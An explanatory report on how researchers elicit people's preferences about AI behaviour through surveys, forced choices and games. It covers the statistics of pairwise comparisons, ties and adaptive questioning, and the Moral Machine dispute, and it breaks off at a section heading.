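# Gamified and interactive methods for eliciting human preferences about AI behaviour

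## What do games, forced choices and surveys each measure?

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal their preferences or beliefs. Pollsters, economists and psychologists have practised it for decades, using questionnaires, imaginary purchases and laboratory gambles. Researchers now use the same tools to learn how people want AI systems to behave and what they believe about them. Most of this work concerns assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Some researchers ask people directly what they want, while others infer it from the choices people make in an interactive task, which is sometimes designed as a game.

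A preference here is a ranking of one option, usually an AI behaviour, over another. A belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, for example that an AI wrote a certain text. This difference affects task design because researchers can score a belief about authorship against the facts, but they have no correct answer for scoring a preference.

AI developers have a practical reason to care what these methods measure, because whatever annotators' judgements measure ends up shaping the assistant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses from a model and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well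 with the reward model.

Developers often hope these methods measure people's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans that way because the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as guiding principles that hold across situations, and preferences as comparative priorities among particular options. Substituting preferences for values loses information, because someone who prefers a refusal in one conversation may prize safety in general, or may just distrust that assistant on that subject.

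### One request, three tasks

Suppose a healthy adult tells an assistant that they intend to live on water alone for five days, and asks for a day-by-day plan. This is legal but risky. The assistant could write the plan, warn of the dangers and then write the plan, or refuse. These three responses are enough for this example, though some studies distinguish more. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses five: flat refusal, refusal with reasons, redirection, vague partial help and full compliance.

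A researcher could ask people to rate a statement such as "An AI assistant should warn people before it helps with something risky" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Rating items like this are common. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public dataset called PRISM, whose participants rated statements such as "It is important that an AI language model... produces factual and informative responses" from 0 to 100. Respondents see no plan, warning or refusal. They report their priorities in general, and they can rate many things as important at once. PRISM participants gave helpfulness an average of about 90 and factuality about 89, so a developer can learn little from these ratings about which one they would give up for the other.

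The researcher could instead write out the three responses in full and show them two at a time. This is a forced choice if the respondent has to pick one and cannot answer "equal" or "neither". Further rounds would use other risky requests, such as a solo hike in winter, with warnings that are long or short, friendly or stern. With enough rounds, the researcher can estimate how much a warning adds to a response's chance of being chosen, without the respondent having to say that warnings matter. Varying several features at once and estimating the weight of each from the choices is called conjoint analysis.

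A single choice does not show why the person made it, however. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who installs solar panels, whose motive may be sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither. Likewise, a person who picks the refusal over the fasting plan may want assistants to be cautious, or may have found the plan badly written.

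The third version is a game. The player sees the same pairs of responses, picks one from each pair, and learns which company's model wrote each response only after picking. The player earns points and, at the end, gets a card to share with friends that names the model they picked most often. Withholding the names until after the pick is called delayed revelation, and blind comparisons of AI models use it too. It prevents the names from influencing the current pick, but in later rounds a player who has begun to recognise one model's style may be choosing a favourite. If the player must also guess which model wrote each response before the names appear, the researcher is collecting beliefs as well as preferences.

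### What "gamified" and "interactive" run together

Strictly, a gamified task uses game elements to collect data. In practice, people use both "gamified" and "interactive" for a set of at least six design features. A task can have any of them without the others.

The *response format* is the kind of answer a respondent can give: a score, a pick from two, a ranking of several, or a division of points. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a comparison of two responses doesn't record how strong the preference is or the reasons for it. Format can also change which response wins. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, independently, judgments on pairs of the same responses, with "equal" allowed. When they turned the scores into rankings (a 5 beats a 4), the two formats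 disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Format probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. Annotators often gave the top score, so many pairs presumably tied on the scale. Annotators also disagreed when they all judged pairs, with one annotator's verdict matching the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, even counting half a match when just one side said "equal".

*Repetition* is the number of judgments one person makes. A one-question poll collects one judgment per person, while a laboratory study may run to a hundred rounds. Repeating an identical item also lets researchers measure response stability, the share of showings in which a person gives their most frequent answer. Somebody who picks the warning-first response in four of five showings has a response stability of 80% on that pair.

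*Adaptation* means that earlier answers determine later questions, as when an interviewer follows up on a surprising remark. It doesn't require a game. Liscio and colleagues worked with a Dutch survey in which residents divided 100 points among energy policies and explained their choices. They propose following up first with the people whose points and explanations conflict most.

The *timing of revelation* refers to whether the respondent learns a withheld fact before answering, after answering, or never.

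*Stakes* are consequences that follow from the answer. In one experiment in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. This gave their choices a real but modest stake without using points or a story.

*Game elements*, in the strict sense, are points, rounds, stories, or a result to share. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare, had forced choices and a shareable result but nothing at stake for the visitor. An ordinary survey that asks people directly what they want can also include a game-like feature such as play money. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants spread a fixed number of coins over social media posts to show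 how much similar content they wanted in their feed.

### Stated and choice-based preferences

That news study calls the coins a measure of "stated" preferences and adapts them from economics, where "stated" has a wider meaning than in most AI research. Economists often call any hypothetical choice stated and reserve "revealed" for choices with real consequences. By that standard, nearly every forced choice between AI responses is a stated preference. AI researchers tend to use the terms differently. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) contrasts preferences that people write out with preferences inferred from their choices, and Chen and colleagues call ratings of concrete responses revealed.

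This report's usage is closer to the AI researchers', but with a plainer name. A *stated preference* is what a person reports about their priorities when asked directly. A *choice-based preference* is what a researcher infers from a person's choices or ratings of concrete options, even hypothetical ones. For example, agreeing that assistants should warn before helping is a stated preference, while rating the warning-first fasting plan 80 out of 100, or picking it over the refusal, indicates a choice-based one. The coins don't fit neatly into either category, because participants put them on concrete posts to say what they wanted in general.

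*Reliability* is the degree to which a method gives the same result when a researcher repeats it under the same conditions, and *validity* is the degree to which it measures what people say it measures. Ghafouri and colleagues show how a method can be reliable without being valid. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If all three give the same answers month after month, their ratings are reliable, but averaging them mixes three different qualities under one label.

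Hegemann and colleagues' own 13-item questionnaire measures how far users feel that a system understands their values and acts on them. The researchers tested the items on 607 people and then on a separate 259, checked that items meant to belong together were correlated, and compared the scores with established measures of trust and creepiness. The agreement among items is limited evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show whether the same person would answer the same way a month later.

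### Limited insight

One objection to simply asking people what they want is that they don't know what drives their own judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

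People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. When students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments with general theories about what ought to influence a person, and are right when the theory happens to fit. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

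For the fasting plan, the argument applies to some questions more than others. People can answer "Which of these two responses do you prefer?" without knowing what caused their preference, but to answer "How much do warnings matter to you?" accurately, they need to know how much a warning actually affects their judgments. Someone may sincerely say they preferred a response for its warning when they actually preferred it for its tidy layout.

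Morris and colleagues have since found good evidence that insight can be much better than this. Their participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes each, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with weights estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Outsiders who tried to work out a person's weights from the choices were less accurate than the person, so participants were drawing on more than general theory. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

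The conditions made accurate self-reports easier, though, because every attribute was labelled on the screen and the researchers had told participants at the start to watch how they chose. A chatbot's response doesn't come with labels for its length, tone and caution. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Limited insight is a serious concern for direct questions about influences that people overlook or would find silly, but less so for influences in plain view.

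### Constructed preferences

The other, more fundamental objection is that people may often have no settled preference to report and form one while answering. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that support this view. The experiments challenge procedure invariance, the assumption in rational choice theory that a person's preference between A and B should not depend on how a researcher measures it.

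Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic compared how gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets with how they priced them. The first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds.

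Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the real preference and prices distort it, and another experiment in the review shows why. Of people choosing between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two programmes equally attractive. From those values, the researchers inferred that only 4% would favour the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to rely on whichever feature looks most important and is easiest to justify. In a further study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

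This is why constructed preference threatens choice tasks as much as surveys. People can easily justify wanting a warning about the dangers of fasting. If the road safety result carries over to chatbots, a series of forced choices could overstate how much people want warnings, and adding rounds would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Real stakes don't remove the problem either. Preference reversals occurred when casino chips were worth 25 cents each, and again when economists used special incentives to try to discredit the finding. Reversals did disappear in later market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Games also provide plenty of repetition and feedback, so they may well produce consistent players. But it is hard to tell from the choices alone whether those players discovered what they wanted or learned a rule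 that earns rewards.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the argument to AI training data and distinguish constructed preferences from the absence of any preference. One PRISM annotator rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A reader can reasonably find the answer balanced or evasive, so each score may reflect a real consideration, and the researchers class this as a constructed preference. Another annotator rated an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers interpret as no preference at all. A forced choice between two such greetings would have made the annotator pick one, and that single choice would have looked the same as a real preference.

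## How is a preference calculated from repeated forced choices?

To turn many forced choices into a measure of how strong a preference is, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a number, its strength, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the gap between the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

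A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen over B, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap can be calculated from the choices as the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins.

Suppose people choose the warning-first fasting plan over the plain plan in 70 of 100 showings, and the plain plan over the refusal in 60 of 100. The gaps in strength are 0.85 and 0.41, which come to 1.25 when added before rounding. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the warning-first plan over the refusal 78% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. With many options and uneven data, software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

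The Elo rating, which chess federations use, applies the same idea but updates the scores after each result. In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) used it to rate nonsense words, because they needed names for their experiments that no participant would favour. They drew up 1,000 four-letter and 1,000 five-letter words, and for each set 400 online workers each judged 50 random pairs. Every word started with 1,000 points. The winner of each pair took 10 points from the loser if their ratings were equal, more if the loser was rated higher and fewer if it was rated lower.

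Sankaran and colleagues' main reason for forcing a choice also applies to chatbot responses. A rater has no settled standard for scoring "camaz" from 1 to 7, but can still say whether it sounds better than "lujaf". People also often tick the middle option on a rating scale when they mean "I don't know". However, the earlier research that Sankaran and colleagues review is mixed. In psychological testing, forced choice was less biased than rating scales but also less reliable.

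### Weights for features

The strength of a whole response doesn't show what people liked about it. In the version of the model with features, a response's strength is a weighted sum, so the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$w_1(x_{1A} - x_{1B}) + w_2(x_{2A} - x_{2B}) + \dots$$

where each *x* is a feature, such as length, and each *w* is its weight. The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options.

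Suppose a warning adds 0.8 to a response's score and every extra 100 words subtracts 0.3. A response that has a warning and is 100 words longer than its rival then has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and people choose it about 62% of the time. A researcher starts with the choices and estimates the advantage from them. If people chose the longer response with the warning 62 times out of 100, the estimated advantage is the log-odds of that choice, ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

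The 0.49 can't be split into separate weights for the warning and the length, because a warning worth 2.0 and a length penalty of 1.5 would give about the same total. To estimate each weight, the researcher needs pairs in which the warning and the length vary separately. With the weights above, a response with a warning would beat an equally long one without it 69% of the time, and a response with 100 extra words would win 43% of the time when neither has a warning.

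The weights have no natural unit. If people chose more hastily and their errors doubled in size, both weights would halve, even though nobody's priorities had changed. The ratio between the weights would stay the same. Here it is 0.8/0.3, so a warning makes up for about 270 extra words. The ratio is safer to compare across studies than either weight.

Many conjoint studies instead report an average marginal effect, which is easier to read. It is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of other features in the study. If the researcher assigned the features at random, the effect of a warning is the share of responses with a warning that people chose minus the share of responses without one that they chose. Suppose one coin flip decides whether each response includes a warning and another decides whether it is 100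 words longer. With the same weights as before, people would choose 59.4% of the responses with a warning and 40.6% of those without one, an average marginal effect of 18.8 percentage points.

But this average also depends on what else the researcher varied. If the long versions were 1,000 words longer instead of 100, length would determine many of the choices, and the effect of a warning would fall to 11.4 points even though people wanted warnings just as much.

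### One percentage, several populations

Very different groups of people could produce the same 62%. Everyone might have the same mild preference and choose the warning 62% of the time. Or 62 people in 100 might firmly want it while the other 38 firmly don't. Or only 24 might want it, while the other 76 don't care and pick at random, giving it another 38 votes.

| Population | Votes for the warning | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would use a "no preference" button |
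|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly in favour | 62% | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| 62 firmly for, 38 firmly against | 62% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 firmly for, 76 indifferent | 62% | 47% | 38% | 76% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of one-off anonymous forced choices can separate such cases. Repeating questions to the same people measures lasting disagreement, because the gap between the third and fourth columns of the table is exactly half the variance between people's average answers. Repeats don't reveal indifference unless people can also decline to choose. Otherwise, someone who answers at random because they don't care looks the same as someone who finds the two options evenly balanced.

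If everyone leans mildly the same way, a developer can use one default, but if the public is split into firm camps, a setting that users can change makes more sense. The proof assumes that indifferent people are equally likely to choose either option and that a person's second answer is independent of the first. The second assumption fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a mild preference look firm.

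Researchers need repeated choices from each person even if they only want the average preference across people. Suppose 30 people in 100 want the warning badly, with log-odds of 3, and choose it 95% of the time. The other 70 slightly prefer to go without, with log-odds of −1, and choose it 27% of the time. The warning gets only 47% of the votes, yet the average log-odds are 0.2 in its favour. Earlier work proved that a single comparison per person can't recover the average, however many people take part. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on that proof and shows that the number of repeats needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of how finely the researcher wants to separate the options.

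Public voting sites fall short of this. LM Arena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, an average of fewer than three each. Even with enough repeats, averaging preference strengths across people treats everyone's log-odds as if they were on one scale, so a person who clicks carelessly is counted as having weak preferences.

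### How many choices, and which pair next?

A split of 62 to 38 in 100 independent choices has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the advantage in log-odds could lie between 0.1 and 0.9. With 1,000 choices, the log-odds range narrows to 0.36 to 0.62. In general, halving the error takes four times as many choices. A hundred choices made by ten people are also weaker evidence of what the public prefers than one choice each from a hundred people.

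Choosing pairs well can cut these numbers a lot. The information in a choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance that A wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 match, so one even match provides nearly as much information as three 90–10 matches. The pair must also differ on the features whose weights are still uncertain, since a choice between two identical responses would split 50–50 and provide no information about the weights. An adaptive procedure estimates the weights after each answer, works out which available pair would reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and shows that pair next. In the fasting example, once it is clear that people like warnings and dislike length, a useful pair would make them choose between a warning and about 270 fewer words.

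*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used such a procedure to learn what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared the results of two whole allocation systems on six measures, whereas earlier studies often asked which of two patients should get an organ. The measures included years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance that hearts travel. Each participant's answers were used to calculate a linear utility function, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the products.

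The procedure starts with all possible sets of six weights. Each answer rules out the sets that contradict it, and the next question aims to split the remaining sets roughly in half. After at most 30 of these questions, a second stage works through a fine grid of candidates until it reaches a preset precision. In simulations with six measures, random questions failed to reach the target precision within 250 comparisons. The 26 people who finished needed an average of 39.8 comparisons, ranging from 17 to 74.

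Each of them then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the formula, which predicted 75.8% of the answers. That figure counts nearly every "too close to call" answer as a miss, because the formula almost never produces an exact tie. Without those answers, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most misses were narrow, and accuracy rose to 93.6% when Zilberstein and colleagues counted predictions as correct if they were off by no more than 0.1 in utility.

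Around 40 well-chosen comparisons can therefore give a usable summary of one person's trade-offs among six clearly labelled measures. A chatbot response has more features, and they aren't labelled. The participants came from academic communities, and the results exclude those who gave up, after about eight questions on average. The validation questions had the same format as the earlier ones, so they test whether the formula predicts more answers of the same kind, not whether people would endorse the resulting policy. The study's main result is that an allocation policy optimised for the average weights achieved 95% of the best possible score in simulation, against 66% for current US policy. That score is the elicited utility itself, so any error in the weights carries over to it.

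### A profile from ten choices

In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) try to adjust a language model to one person straight away, using far fewer choices. Users see about ten pairs of statements and pick the statement in each pair that they agree with more. In one pair, for instance, the first statement is that sarcastic humour is acceptable in almost all contexts, and the second is that the user prefers sincere, empathetic language even in criticism. Each pick moves the user's profile a little along one dimension, in this case towards sarcasm or sincerity.

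To act on the profile, the system needs a matching direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). The researchers find this direction by having the model process text in two opposite styles, averaging the activations for each style and subtracting one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes pushes its text towards the chosen style without retraining.

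In a pilot with 20 people, most finished the choices within three minutes. About 70–85% of participants then felt that text written with the adjustment was closer to the preference they had declared. This suggests that the steering works, but it is weak evidence that the ten choices capture people's preferences, because for several participants the researchers derived the adjustment from a few sample texts that the person had liked or disliked. A tougher test would also have included text steered with someone else's profile.

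The workflow also skips most of the estimation described above. Each pick moves the profile by a set amount, and roughly one question per dimension is too few to distinguish a firm preference from a random pick. The method collects stated preferences in a forced-choice format, because the choices are not between responses.

### Do the assumptions hold?

All of these calculations rest on assumptions about how people choose. The most convenient is that each feature adds a fixed amount to an option's value, but that amount can depend on the task or on other features. A warning may be worth 0.8 in a fasting plan and nothing in a cake recipe. In decisions about kidneys, the number of a patient's dependants may matter more if the patient is young. Researchers can add such combinations to the model, but six features make 15 possible pairs and fifteen make 105, which is too many to estimate from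 one person's 40 choices.

The heart-transplant study offers some support for simple addition. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the participants' choices and written explanations, and had the models predict the validation answers of the 13 people who had explained themselves. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the linear formula. But a language model can do worse than the formula for many reasons, so this is only mild evidence that the participants' preferences were linear.

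Transitivity is the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bradley-Terry strengths can't represent a cycle, in which that person prefers C to A instead, and the software will produce a consistent ranking even if the choices contain cycles. Sankaran and colleagues checked for intransitive choices by sorting their words into five groups by rating and counting how often a word beat a higher group but not a lower one. They found at least one such violation for 36% of the five-letter words and 49.5% of the four-letter words. They recommend removing these words when a study needs a coherent ranking.

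Many of these breaks are probably due to chance. Each word had about 40 comparisons, or eight against each group, and a word that truly wins 55% of the time will win fewer than four out of eight in about a quarter of cases. Pooled data can also contain cycles even when every person is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank warning, plan, refusal in that order, another third rank plan, refusal, warning, and the rest rank refusal, warning, plan. Two-thirds then prefer the warning to the plan, two-thirds the plan to the refusal, and two-thirds the refusal to the warning. Researchers can drop an awkward nonsense word without harm, but a study of AI behaviour can hardly drop refusals because the public is divided about them, so it would do better to report the cycle.

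The model also treats errors as random and equally likely for any two pairs with the same gap. A habit of picking the right-hand option, as the stocking shoppers had, breaks this assumption, but researchers can cancel it out by shuffling positions. It is harder to correct for some pairs being more difficult to compare than others. A split of 62 to 38 might reflect a small advantage that is easy to see or a large one that is hard to spot in two long texts. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, researchers can't tell from choices between two options how hard each comparison was. If long responses are harder to compare, their features will seem to matter less than they do.

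### Ties and indecision

Indifference is common enough that a preference calculation should account for it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, annotators compared pairs of responses on several criteria and could call a tie. They called ties in 13.8% of comparisons on overall quality, 42.7% on relevance and 94.6% on safety. If they had been forced to choose on safety, nearly all of their picks would have been arbitrary.

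If people can choose a tie, the calculation needs a rule for counting ties. A common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win for both responses. Rao and Kupper's model, described in *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025), instead adds a number θ that lowers each response's chance of winning. If θ is 1.5, the response with the 0.5 advantage wins 52% of the time, loses 29% and ties 19%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that an extended form of this model matched real chatbot votes more closely than Bradley-Terry did, whether Bradley-Terry counted ties as half-wins or left them out.

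A tie may be more informative about the question than about the two responses. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes in the three datasets that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines, and leaving them out when updating the chatbots' ratings made predictions 1–3% more accurate. One plausible reason is that two chatbots of very different ability will still tie on a question that is easy for both. If so, treating ties as a sign of equal ability wrongly pulls their ratings together.

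In moral choices, "no preference" can mean several things. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 60 people which of two patients should get a kidney, and gave another 62 people the extra option of flipping a coin. The forced group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patients. If coin flips only replaced guesses between equals, the second group's share should have been about the same. It was 89% with the coin flips left out and 77% with them split evenly, so neither of these usual shortcuts reproduces the forced group's result.

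They then fitted competing explanations of indecision to half of each person's 40 choices and tested them on the other half. People might be undecided because the patients are too similar, because both or neither seem deserving, or because each is better in some respect. No single explanation was clearly best. Similarity was the best account for 27% of those who ever used the coin, and two deserving patients for 21%. Modelling indecision also improved predictions when people couldn't flip a coin. For a typical person in the forced group, the better models gave the actual choices a probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the standard model. In one of those better models, people hesitate most when the patients differ most, which makes little sense, so 20 choices are probably too few to identify anyone's reasons. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that hesitation always means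 the options are about equal.

### When adaptive selection misleads

Adaptive selection makes all of these assumptions matter more, because it uses the model to decide which questions to ask. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people with known preferences, comparing two adaptive methods with random pairs over 5 to 50 questions. When the simulated people had stable, additive preferences and made ordinary mistakes on close choices, the better adaptive method learned their preferences faster than random questioning, even when mistakes were frequent.

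It lost that advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. It also did badly when a person changed their mind partway through. It recovered quickly with five features, but with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods did no better than random pairs and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to refine a preference the person no longer held. Such changes are a realistic worry for unfamiliar moral questions, because *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people in a kidney-allocation study often weighed the same features differently from one day to the next.

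Adaptive selection can also work poorly when the procedure uses the wrong model of how people choose. Some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 regardless of exact age, while the procedure assumed weighted sums. For these people, adaptive selection gained little over random pairs, and with few features it was often no better or even worse. Similarly, if the procedure in a chatbot study has no feature for tone, it will keep refining its estimates for warnings and length, and its choice of pairs will not reveal the omission.

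Keswani and colleagues worked only with simulations, so how often these problems occur with real people is an open question. By design, though, adaptive procedures select close calls, the pairs on which people are most likely to waver or not care. The responses shown are also no longer a random mix, so a researcher can't calculate average marginal effects directly from the raw shares. A sensible precaution is to reserve some rounds for random pairs, as the heart-transplant study did with its ten validation questions. If the fitted weights predict those choices much worse than the adaptive ones, the model is probably missing something, or the person has changed their mind.

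## Why did the Moral Machine and a direct survey disagree?

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving car crashes, produced the largest collection of forced choices about how a machine should behave. Players tended to save the young over the old, people of high status over people of low status and, by a smaller margin, women over men. When two psychologists asked similar questions in a survey that also offered the answer "treat both equally", most respondents chose it. The two teams argued in *Nature* in 2020 about why the results differed, and other researchers have since tried to explain it.

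### A study built as a game

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched the Moral Machine site in June 2016 and describe it in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The player sees two drawings of the same accident. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it can stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The player answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings.

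Each session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six dimensions: the characters' gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. The other dilemma is entirely random. In every dilemma, the Moral Machine also randomises which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine dimensions and about 26 million possible dilemmas. After the last dilemma, players see a summary of which character they saved most, which they sacrificed most, and how their priorities compare with everyone else's, which they can share with friends.

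The team wanted both to collect data and to get the public thinking about machines that make moral decisions. In the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Edmond Awad says that some of the team's choices were "not ideal for a scientific experiment" but helped them reach more people. For example, they wanted to know as much as possible about the players, but they asked few questions and kept text to a minimum. They also added characters outside the nine dimensions, such as criminals and pregnant women, mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive. *Inside the Moral Machine*, the team's own account of the project, mentions sharing buttons made for particular languages.

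Heavy traffic crashed the site constantly in its first weeks. By December 2017, it had recorded 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, a later project page on one researcher's site, Rahwan.me, gives a total of over 100 million decisions.

These compromises meant that players could misread a drawing, since the written description of the characters appeared only if they clicked a button. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who had opened the descriptions, so unclear pictures seem to have weakened the effects rather than created them. A more serious problem was that players could state general preferences only on an optional page after the game, and that page became central to the dispute.

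### The nine effects

The team used conjoint analysis to estimate an average marginal effect for each dimension. For age, this is how much more often young characters survived than old ones. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine, given here in percentage points:

- humans over pets: 58
- more lives over fewer: 51
- young over old: 49
- pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally: 35
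- higher over lower social status: 35
- fit over unfit: 16
- women over men: 12
- pedestrians over passengers: 10
- staying on course over swerving: 6

The 49-point effect for age is the difference between two survival rates, not the percentage of players who favoured the young. In dilemmas that set young characters against old ones, the young survived about 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5%. The same calculation gives women a survival rate of about 56% against men.

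The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and much stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American countries.

Awad and colleagues suggested that the three largest effects could serve as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics for policymakers to consider. They didn't say governments should adopt the public's preferences. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions by age in 2017, and the team advised policymakers who did the same to prepare for a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. But they did present participants' choices as evidence of how citizens want cars to resolve such dilemmas, and critics attacked that claim.

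### Adding an equal option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the game itself had produced some of these preferences. A wish to treat people alike is hard to detect if every player has to choose who dies. Their first study included 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to roughly match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered eight questions, without drawings, about how self-driving cars should be programmed, such as whether to kill men and save women or the reverse. About half could choose only between two such answers, while the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

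When participants had only two answers to choose from, 87.7% saved women over men, 96.1% saved children over elderly people and 99.6% saved more lives over fewer. When equal treatment was offered as a third answer, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and 77.3% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where 60.0% wanted to save more people and 39.7% wanted equal treatment.

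Bigman and Gray say that the results of their two-answer survey closely match the Moral Machine's. The preferences run in the same direction, but their size sometimes differs. Women survived 56% of the time in the game, compared with 87.7% in the two-answer survey. A player who hardly cares about gender can decide by the traffic light, or by who is in the car. Someone asked only about gender has nothing else to go on, so even a very faint preference determines the answer. If most people lean the same way, the result looks nearly unanimous. The 87.7% is therefore a poor measure of how much gender matters to anyone.

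The second study addressed an obvious weakness of the first, whose equal answer didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans the same questions with a new third answer, in which the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature in question, such as whether the person was a man or a woman. Most people still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%). But 53.1% wanted to spare the law-abiding, and 81.6% wanted to save more lives.

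In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided by "structural" features, such as how many people would die and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9% of the time. But this was itself a forced choice between two packages of features, so a person who wants cars to protect children but hates the idea of cars that favour the rich has to reject the second car. The result is good evidence that people don't want the whole package, but it doesn't show what they think of each part.

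### The missing word and the sliders

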